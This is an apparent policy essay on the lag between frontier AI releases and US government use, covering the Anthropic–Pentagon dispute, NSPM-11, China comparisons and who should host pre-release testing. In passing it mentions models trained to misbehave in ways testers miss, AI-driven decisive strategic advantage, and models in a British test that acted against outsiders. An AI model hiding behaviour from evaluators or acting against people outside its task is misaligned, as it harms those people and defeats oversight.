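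The worry about hidden behaviour has some basis, because a developer could train a model to behave badly in ways that testers miss. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI are black boxes too. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was testing them as replacements for Claude.

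The dispute also showed that agencies can act quickly on a clear order. Immediately after Trump's announcement, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service and the personnel office blocked it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders. The Defense Department, which used Claude more extensively, gave its offices 180 days to remove it.

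### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results conflict in spirit, but both can stand.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and one version of the designation on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Civilian agencies could therefore legally use the model when it arrived. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors doing unrelated business with the company. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose its own AI suppliers. A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

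The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other version of the designation, which the Pentagon based on a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, the court refused to suspend the designation. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

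Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Congress might also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about a July hearing, mentions a defence bill that would bar supply-chain designations of American companies merely for declining contract terms.

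### What NSPM-11 asks of suppliers

Three clauses of NSPM-11 bear directly on the use lag.

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the ability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. It also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. On the evidence in Judge Lin's court, installed copies of Claude already met this standard, at least technically. A model on the developer's servers normally doesn't, because the developer can switch it off. Agencies that follow the clause strictly would therefore prefer installed copies, which take longer to set up and replace.

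The clause also wouldn't have saved the NSA's access in June. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 because of a government order, and section 2(c) restricts only companies and adversaries.

In section 3(b) of the memorandum, Trump told agencies to end companies' contracts and subcontracted work if the companies show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception within 30 days to two White House advisers. The memorandum lists testing arrangements and the sharing of threat intelligence as possible reasons for an exception. An agency could therefore keep testing a developer's unreleased models after it stopped buying the finished ones. But the developer might be less willing to help a government that had just cancelled its contracts.

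It's less clear whether a contractual limit like Anthropic's would trigger termination. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz treat the clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use. But Section 2(c) is about a company's ability to prevent use, and Anthropic said it had no technical means to enforce its two limits. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer quoted by Breaking Defense, is waiting to see how officials write the policy into contracts.

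Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues that section 2(c) settles who controls an installed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set the legal limits. That would probably also reduce delay, because agencies wouldn't have to negotiate these limits separately with each developer.

Section 4(a), the clause most directly about speed, gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The stated aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Having several suppliers would also make it less disruptive to drop one, as the Pentagon was trying to do with Anthropic.

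That aim is too modest for a case like Mythos Preview. The public couldn't use the model in April, so an agency with the same access as the public would have had none. Section 4(a) would help an agency use a model sooner after its release, but the argument for early access concerns the months before release.

### What a delay costs in model progress

The evaluation group METR offers a way to compare these delays with the speed of AI development. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If the trend holds for t days:

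- Growth in time horizon = 2<sup>t/110</sup>

The table applies this to delays from this section and to a 30-day delay for comparison.

| Delay | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to NSA use of Mythos Preview, at most | 12 | 1.1 times |
| Release of GPT-5.6 to reported government availability | 26 | 1.2 times |
| A 30-day delay | 30 | 1.2 times |
| Announcement to CISA's full access to Mythos Preview | 64 | 1.5 times |
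| Deadline for new purchasing procedures under section 4(a) | 120 | 2.1 times |
| Removal of Claude from Pentagon systems | 180 | 3.1 times |
| Longest single exception under section 3(b) | 365 | 10 times |
| Vetting of Anthropic for top secret work | 548 | 32 times |

If the best model can handle a 10-hour task when an agency starts its paperwork, the best model should be able to handle a task of about 21 hours 120 days later, and about 100 hours after a year. An agency that is always 120 days late would be using models with slightly less than half the time horizon of the newest ones. The gap in hours would keep growing, even though the ratio stayed the same.

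The last row matters mostly for new suppliers, because a company that already has its clearance doesn't wait another 18 months for its next model. A small developer with an unusually good model might wait that long, and by then its model would be far behind the frontier. Agencies that want several suppliers, as section 4(a) requires, would benefit from starting to vet companies before they need them.

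These figures don't measure military usefulness. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model with a 100-hour time horizon isn't ten times as useful to a commander as one with a 10-hour horizon. The newer model may not help an intelligence analyst who needs a short report translated, but it may greatly help a team trying to break into its own network, because a small improvement can be enough to complete an attack that always failed before. Many military tasks also depend on secret data, damaged equipment or an enemy who adapts, and METR's trend is weak evidence of how well models do on those.

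A success rate of half is also much too low for many military uses. An agency searching for software flaws can tolerate failed attempts because staff can check each result, but it can't tolerate them when a model recommends a target. The trend could also slow, and the yearly figure is especially sensitive to that. If the doubling time were six months, time horizons would grow fourfold in a year instead of tenfold.

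Some delay is useful. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen". On METR's trend, an agency that spends a month on security tests falls behind by a factor of about 1.2 in time horizon, which is a reasonable delay for finding out whether a model leaks data or fails under attack. A month spent waiting for someone to decide who may use the model sets the agency back just as far and produces no such information.

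## Whether the delay decides competition between states

A slow agency loses ground to a foreign rival only if the rival is faster. Many people now worry that China is faster. They argue that a country can lead in developing AI and still fall behind if a rival government puts similar technology to use sooner.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats model quality as the most important part of the competition, but says China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services "quicker and more effectively" and selling cheap AI around the world. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* goes further and calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" to armed forces, because they take years to absorb AI.

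### An invented example

Suppose state A develops a new AI capability and takes 18 months to field it (get it into regular use). State B develops an equivalent 7.5 months after state A does, then takes another 9 months to field it. The 7.5-month gap is the midpoint of Rosen and Covino's estimate of how far China is behind, but the two fielding times are invented.

- State A fields the capability in month 18.
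- State B fields it in month 7.5 + 9 = 16.5.
- A's lead in use = A's development lead + B's fielding time − A's fielding time = 7.5 + 9 − 18 = −1.5 months

B is therefore first by about six weeks. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | A fields in month | B fields in month | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 16.5 | B by 1.5 months |
| A's development lead is 4 months | 18 | 13 | B by 5 months |
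| A's development lead is 12 months | 18 | 21 | A by 3 months |
| A takes 12 months to field | 12 | 16.5 | A by 4.5 months |
| A takes 24 months to field | 24 | 16.5 | B by 7.5 months |
| B takes 6 months to field | 18 | 13.5 | B by 4.5 months |
| B takes 18 months to field | 18 | 25.5 | A by 7.5 months |

The two states tie if A takes 16.5 months, if B takes 10.5, or if A's development lead is 9 months. A month saved in A's agencies helps A as much as a month added to its development lead. It may also cost much less money, since sometimes A only needs to decide sooner who may use a model.

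Early collaboration could change the result. Suppose four of A's 18 months pass between the capability's first appearance and the model's release. An agency with access from the beginning could save up to four months and field the capability as early as month 14, 2.5 months before B. It would save no time if another office then spent four months deciding what to do. If spies used the collaboration to steal research that brought B's development forward by four months, B would field the capability in month 12.5 and be first again.

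The example follows a single capability, but both states keep developing new models. Suppose that once the first model is in service, A needs three months to install each new one and B needs two. A would then be using models three months behind its own frontier, while B would be using models 9.5 months behind A's frontier. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, A's models could handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as B's could. B would have been ahead only from month 16.5 to month 18.

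B could still do lasting damage in those six weeks by breaking into A's networks and staying there. For most other purposes, the time it takes to replace a model probably matters more in a long competition than the time it takes to field the first one.

### Horowitz on money and organisational change

Two armed forces can have the same technology and get very different results from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the difference with his adoption capacity theory, which holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Expensive hardware keeps poorer countries out. Organisational change is a bigger problem for established powers, particularly if an innovation threatens the people who run the armed forces or changes what they see as their main job. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the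 Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI.

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first thought of carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. Similarly, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly.

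Horowitz expected some uses of AI to meet much less resistance than others. Project Maven, a US military programme that began by using AI to analyse drone video, didn't threaten any high-status job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, might have threatened pilots' jobs, and the US military didn't fund its production.

This suggests early access to a model helps most when staff can use it in the jobs they already do. The NSA, which already looked for software flaws, was using Mythos Preview within 12 days of its announcement. An air force that had to replace crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would gain much less from seeing a model four months early, unless its leaders used those months to start reorganising.

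Horowitz was less sure how much being first would be worth. If military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and the first country to use it would soon lose its advantage. If the most useful military systems came from secret research, or needed computing power that few countries could afford, the advantage would last longer. In his later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's many uses to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

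The 2018 article was about systems built for a single task, but today's frontier models are much more general. The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because an organisation's ability to change is difficult to measure before it has tried. Critics of his earlier work, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, objected that he judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, when their size would have been a better guide. Neither measure helps much in comparing the Pentagon with China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), since both organisations are old and enormous.

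### Ding on spreading a technology widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments focus too much on who invents a technology and too little on how widely a country uses it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how armed forces adopted electricity, which, like AI, has many uses.

The British and US navies took many years to adopt new technology. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half of its battle fleet had a system for aiming and firing the guns together from a central position. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

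Russia's army had advanced electric mines and spent heavily on electrical research and training, but the country's civilian electrical industry was weak. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. German forces could follow Russian marching orders over the radio, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. Ding and Dafoe also checked whether Russia was bad at adopting new technology in general, and found that its submarines, which needed a much narrower range of skills, were close to Britain's in quality. They conclude that a military can fully exploit a general-purpose technology only if it can draw on a strong civilian industry, but they accept that one historical case can't prove this.

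If AI follows electricity's schedule, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. State B's six-week lead and an agency's early look at the next model would then hardly matter. Training ordinary staff and building a large supply of engineers would matter more. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding calls this kind of competition a "diffusion marathon" and says Washington is wrongly training for a sprint.

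Anthropic takes the opposite view on timing. It writes that a government with a new capability in hacking or drone coordination could field it in "weeks, not years". Ding replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's evidence is a discussion of the war in Ukraine. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. He also points to an experiment at OpenAI in which AI wrote all the code for a product. The three engineers in charge had to reorganise their work around the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its work. An army would presumably find such changes much harder.

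Both may be right about different uses. Ding's history is a good guide to how long it takes to change an entire force, which has to retrain people and replace equipment, but a poor guide to hacking, where a small team can use a new model on computers it already has. An agency therefore has good reason to want early access for its cyber teams even if Ding is right about everyone else.

### When a few months could be decisive

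Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that neither the carrier nor electricity is a good comparison. He expects AI systems to take over AI research, so that each generation builds a better one more quickly. In that case, he writes, a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The strongest version of this idea is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*).

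The argument that a short lead could become so valuable depends on progress speeding up a great deal before the rival catches up. METR's trend helps to show why. If time horizons double every 3.6 months in both countries, a country that is 7.5 months ahead has models that can handle tasks about four times as long, and that ratio stays the same however long the race continues. But if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months and the rival stayed 7.5 months behind, the ratio would rise to about 18.

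A large advantage in AI might not be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country may need to be many generations ahead, since a rival only slightly behind would have nearly the same abilities. It also notes that robotics is progressing slowly, so the leader may not be able to turn better designs into weapons fast enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country wouldn't necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

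So far the evidence favours the sceptics. AI already helps to build new models, but the gap between American and Chinese models was shorter in 2026 than in 2025, whereas a self-reinforcing lead would have grown. Anthropic thinks that better enforcement of chip export controls and measures against distillation could still produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, and a lead that depends on export controls might be temporary, since it could end when the rival learns to make its own chips.

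If Aschenbrenner is right, early collaboration is more important than under either of the other views, and it has a different purpose. The most important work would happen inside the company, so the government would need people there to understand that work and stop spies from stealing it. How quickly the army buys software would matter much less.

But a government that joined such a project openly could make it a target. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, through anything from secret cyber attacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

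### How quickly the Chinese state adopts AI

If State B stands for China, its nine months are the weakest part of the invented example, because nobody outside China has measured how long its agencies take to field a frontier model. The development gap is better understood, and is probably four to seven months for cyber ability.

With a gap that short, China could field a capability first without being twice as fast as the United States. If American agencies took 18 months, China would be first if it took less than 14 months with a four-month gap, or less than 11 months with a seven-month gap. So the claim deserves to be taken seriously, but it needs evidence that the Chinese state is faster.

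People who think China is faster often cite military-civil fusion, its national strategy for sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Cipher Brief writes that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. It gives no example of how long a Chinese project took.

Fusion is a broad policy that works largely through plans, funding and contracts, while some laws put more direct pressure on companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so officials could presumably demand an AI developer's help. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws to a government ministry. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist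 Party would have had first access to it. Ding sees "some validity" in this, but cites a study that found it unclear which companies the 2021 rules cover and doubtful that the ministry could handle all the reports.

Legal power would help the Chinese state most with getting access. The state would still have to train soldiers, clean up data and persuade generals to change their plans. CISA's experience in 2026 suggests that access can be a large part of the delay, but access can't explain all of an 18-month fielding time.

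Procurement studies show that the PLA buys a lot of AI. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020, and its *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Private companies won many of these contracts, though state-owned defence firms and research institutes remained among the leading suppliers. This is good evidence that military-civil fusion has opened the military market to newer companies. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly the PLA adopts AI, because contract notices don't show when anyone began using the product. The most secret purchases are also missing from public records.

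There are a few signs of quick adoption. In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a Chinese military hospital reported using a version of it. That was quick, but DeepSeek had published the weights, and helping doctors is easier than directing weapons. Anthropic says that the PLA is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber attacks. Such purchases show what the PLA wants, but don't mean that the swarms work.

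Other evidence suggests that China is slower. Ding says that a measure he developed for a forthcoming paper shows China "significantly behind" the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian users. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed articles by Chinese defence experts, many of whom worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust. American officers have much the same complaints.

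Comparisons of the two economies disagree too. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. He also sorted the indicators in a global innovation index into those that measure invention and those that measure how well a country spreads technology:

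| Average world rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Spreading technology | 47.2 | 26.9 |

On these 2020 figures, China was almost as good as the United States at inventing but much worse at spreading its inventions. However, Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in using AI across its economy, including factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%. Ding's figures predate today's models, and he told the senators that his argument applies less to military power.

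This evidence doesn't support a general fielding time of nine months for China, but it doesn't rule out nine months or less for a priority such as hacking. If both countries took 18 months, the United States would keep its whole development lead. American officials have good reason to shorten their own delays whether or not China is faster, because those delays also leave hospitals and power companies exposed to criminals.

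### When haste harms the user

In the invented example, fielding a system counts as a success no matter when it happens. But a state that fields a system before its staff can use it safely may be worse off than one that waits.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, by then an AI-enabled targeting system run by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

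AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November.

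The public evidence doesn't establish that AI caused the strike. In many wars, armed forces with outdated information have hit the wrong buildings without using AI. But the pace is a reasonable concern. When staff use AI to process more targets in a day, they also have more old records to check, and each target gets less attention unless more people are checking.

Supporters of rapid adoption reply that AI can make strikes more accurate. The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that AI can help protect troops and enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This could well be true of a system with current data and enough people to check its work, but the fact sheet gives no figures. Small Wars Journal notes that NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI but drops the many layers of pre-deployment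 review that the Biden administration required. Holding commanders responsible for mistakes may make them more cautious, but it doesn't detect software faults before the system is used.

Taking more care could also help a state compete. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's long-run position depends on the benefit that remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI later but manages those risks better could overtake one that started earlier. In the invented example, suppose B had to withdraw its system in month 17 for three months of repairs. If A fielded a well-tested system in month 18, only A would have a working system for the next two months.

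Jackson's argument depends on how common and how damaging AI accidents turn out to be. It is also weaker in cyber defence, because attackers can exploit the same flaws while defenders wait.

### The race as an argument against rules

Companies and politicians can use the fear of falling behind to oppose rules they dislike for other reasons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". In a speech at a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and also spoke of authoritarian regimes using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces.

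Abiri argues that this reasoning works only if a lead gained by deregulation lasts, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three premises. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He says it makes little sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months.

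The short lead can support the opposite conclusion, though, because a rule that delayed every model by three months would use up most of that lead. The delay may still be worthwhile if tests find serious flaws, especially if agencies and power companies can use the model for defence before its public release.

Much of the delay in 2026, such as CISA's wait for Mythos Preview, had little to do with safety rules. The government can cut such delays without weakening any tests.

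Anthropic accepts that a close race makes AI less safe by putting companies and governments under pressure to skip precautions. It concludes that democracies should build a bigger lead, mainly through tighter controls on chips. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would produce safer AI, and warns that stricter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but officials should look for support for it from people who don't sell AI models.

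### How a rival might respond

Chinese officials can easily see the close ties between American agencies and AI developers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic that embeds cleared AI specialists to test and strengthen commercial models for national security work. Chinese officials may decide they need similar cooperation from Alibaba or Moonshot.

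In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how such a reaction could grow. In their model, a threat from one country leads another to put more electricity, water, chips and skilled workers into AI. The first country may then build faster, or try to damage its rival's resources, as Iran did when it targeted data centres with drones. The model is a diagram of causes without measured values, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an arms race is. It also doesn't cover ties between agencies and developers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race is itself a serious danger to US security, particularly if each side expects the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and permanent.

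Joint testing is especially easy for a rival state to misread. Testing whether a model can break into a power station's controls helps a defender decide what to repair, and the same results would help an attacker plan. An American official may honestly describe the test as defensive, but a Chinese official has no way to check whether that is true.

China made military-civil fusion a national strategy long before the US government tested its first unreleased model in 2024, so it would probably want close ties with its AI developers whatever the US did. Mythos Preview also drew attention in China, where a cyber security analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" and said China was still sharpening its swords. If Chinese officials are mainly reacting to what American models can do, hiding the government's role in testing those models would not reassure them.

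The two governments have begun to talk about some of these dangers:

- In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned protocol on best practices, meant to keep the most powerful models away from groups other than states.
- After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.
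- In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Even if both leaders meant it, they could easily disagree about how much human involvement it requires, since a person who approves a target after a few seconds is involved in the decision.

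Bessent has claimed that China is willing to talk only because the United States is ahead. Anthropic similarly expects talks on safety to go best when America has a large lead. The American lead may be part of the explanation, but both countries also have their own reasons to keep powerful models away from terrorists and to avoid a war triggered by an accident.

None of the public accounts of the talks mentions government testing of unreleased models, but the incident channel could still be useful for such testing. If a model in an American test acted against a Chinese hospital or power company, as models in a British test did against outsiders in July, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly.

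## Which body should hold the access

A foreign government's reaction to an American test depends partly on who runs it. Chinese officials can believe that a standards office is testing for defensive purposes, but that is much harder to believe of an agency whose job includes breaking into Chinese networks. American companies and allied governments have similar worries, so the choice of body matters even if every candidate would run the same tests.

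The four main candidates are the Commerce Department's testing centre, the NSA, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and independent assessors (outside organisations that test models under contract).

| Host | Expertise | Clearances | Trust from companies | Public reporting | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian testing centre | Broad, but with few staff | Some, with help from other agencies | Good, with agreements since 2024 | Regular until June 2026 | Also promotes American AI |
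| NSA | Deepest in hacking and encryption | All staff | Mixed, because it is a spy agency | Very little | Can use the flaws it finds |
| National laboratories | Deepest in nuclear weapons | Many staff | Good with several developers | Some research papers | Use the companies' models themselves |
| Independent assessors | Varies | Some organisations have them | Little tested on secret models | Depends on the contract | Depends on who pays |

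The United States has so far divided the work. The testing centre holds the agreements with developers, the NSA's director decides which models pass the cyber threshold, and officials from several offices share the reviews under the August framework.

The laboratories are the obvious choice for nuclear questions but an odd one for everything else, and they would be testing their own suppliers. The main disagreement is over whether the NSA or the civilian centre should hold the access.

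### The case for the NSA

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he didn't name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had given it an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from an account on a company's service to a copy of a model on a classified network.

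VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The agency knows which foreign groups are trying to steal the models. It told Lotz that its help lets companies develop the technology "at full speed with confidence".

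VandeHei's claim is too strong for ordinary software. The civilian centre's staff found the attack on ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and NIST credits UK AISI, another civilian body, as a partner in that round of testing. UK AISI has about eight times the American centre's budget and has built some of the hardest public hacking tests. Money therefore explains much of the gap between the NSA and the American centre. Encryption is different because no funding from Congress could give a civilian office decades of secret code-breaking experience within a few years.

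### The case for a civilian lead

Gizmodo notes that OpenAI called for a stronger testing centre in early June, days before the halt to its public reports became known. Developers have practical reasons to prefer a civilian host. They employ many foreign researchers and sell to foreign customers, who may not want a product that an American spy agency has examined in secret. OpenAI also has a self-interested reason, since the centre can suggest improvements but has no power of its own to stop a release.

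Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan's democratic argument that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian centre can also make subjects outside the NSA's speciality, such as biology, part of its core work.

The government can include both bodies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter to two White House officials and asked them to let the testing centre work alongside it. Britain already does something similar. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through UK AISI.

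Giving intelligence services access through a civilian body has advantages over giving it to them directly. The developer deals with one civilian body, and someone outside the services knows which models they can use. However, the civilian body may still not know what the services do with the models.

### A flaw to fix or to keep

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, which often run the same software. Suppose its staff use a new model to find a flaw in a widely sold router. If they tell the manufacturer, American hospitals get a fix, but so do the Chinese offices the NSA wants to spy on. If they keep quiet, the agency can use the flaw to get into those offices, but the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

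The NSA has begun to use AI for both jobs. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

Early access makes the conflict worse. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before banks, power companies and other trusted partners get it. The NSA could spend that time finding flaws that the partners would have reported to be fixed. The public doesn't know whether the framework's terms of use forbid this.

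The US government has a procedure for deciding what to do with a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in November 2017:

1. An agency that finds a flaw which is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, normally within one business day.
3. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation.
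4. If they disagree, specialists have seven business days to look for a compromise.
5. If that fails, an interagency board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The losing side can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, ideally within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

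The board includes the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, so the NSA can't outvote all the members concerned with defence. But outsiders can't tell how well this works. Intelligence officials later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, but they didn't publish how many it kept secret.

The rules don't mention AI, and whether they cover a flaw found with it depends mainly on who finds it:

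- If an NSA employee finds a flaw with a model, the rules apply as they would with any other tool.
- If a developer finds a flaw and reports it straight to the software's manufacturer, no agency has a decision to make.
- If a developer tells an agency under a confidentiality agreement, the case may fall under an exception for agreements with partners. The agency then reports it to the board's chair without the normal review.
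- If a model finds a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher, it's less clear what happens, because the procedure mainly deals with flaws in products and systems.

The number of flaws could be a bigger problem than these gaps. A procedure in which several agencies discuss each flaw for days can handle dozens a year, but a team with a frontier model might submit hundreds. Officials would then have to sort them automatically or approve most without much thought.

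AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. In 2017 RAND researchers estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency that kept 100 flaws secret for six months would expect outsiders to find about three. But open-weight models now match the cyber ability of closed ones in four to seven months, and anyone can then repeat a closed model's search for flaws. The open model won't find exactly the same flaws, but the 2017 estimate is probably much too low for flaws that an AI model found.

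A leaked secret can do severe damage. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and built an attack tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. It warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch.

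The government would reduce the conflict if it told the manufacturer about any flaw it found while testing an unreleased model, unless the board voted within a few days to keep the flaw secret. A civilian host, which has no use for the flaws, could enforce this rule more easily than the NSA. The NSA would object that it might lose valuable access to foreign networks, but it could still search for flaws with models it had licensed in the ordinary way.

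### How the testing centre became quieter

The civilian centre lost much of its independence during 2026:

- April: The White House removes Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he starts as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. At around the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invites two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.
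- May: The Commerce Department deletes a section of its website about the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.
- June: Cairncross and other officials tell the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews.
- August: The White House tells companies that it won't publish the framework for reviewing models.
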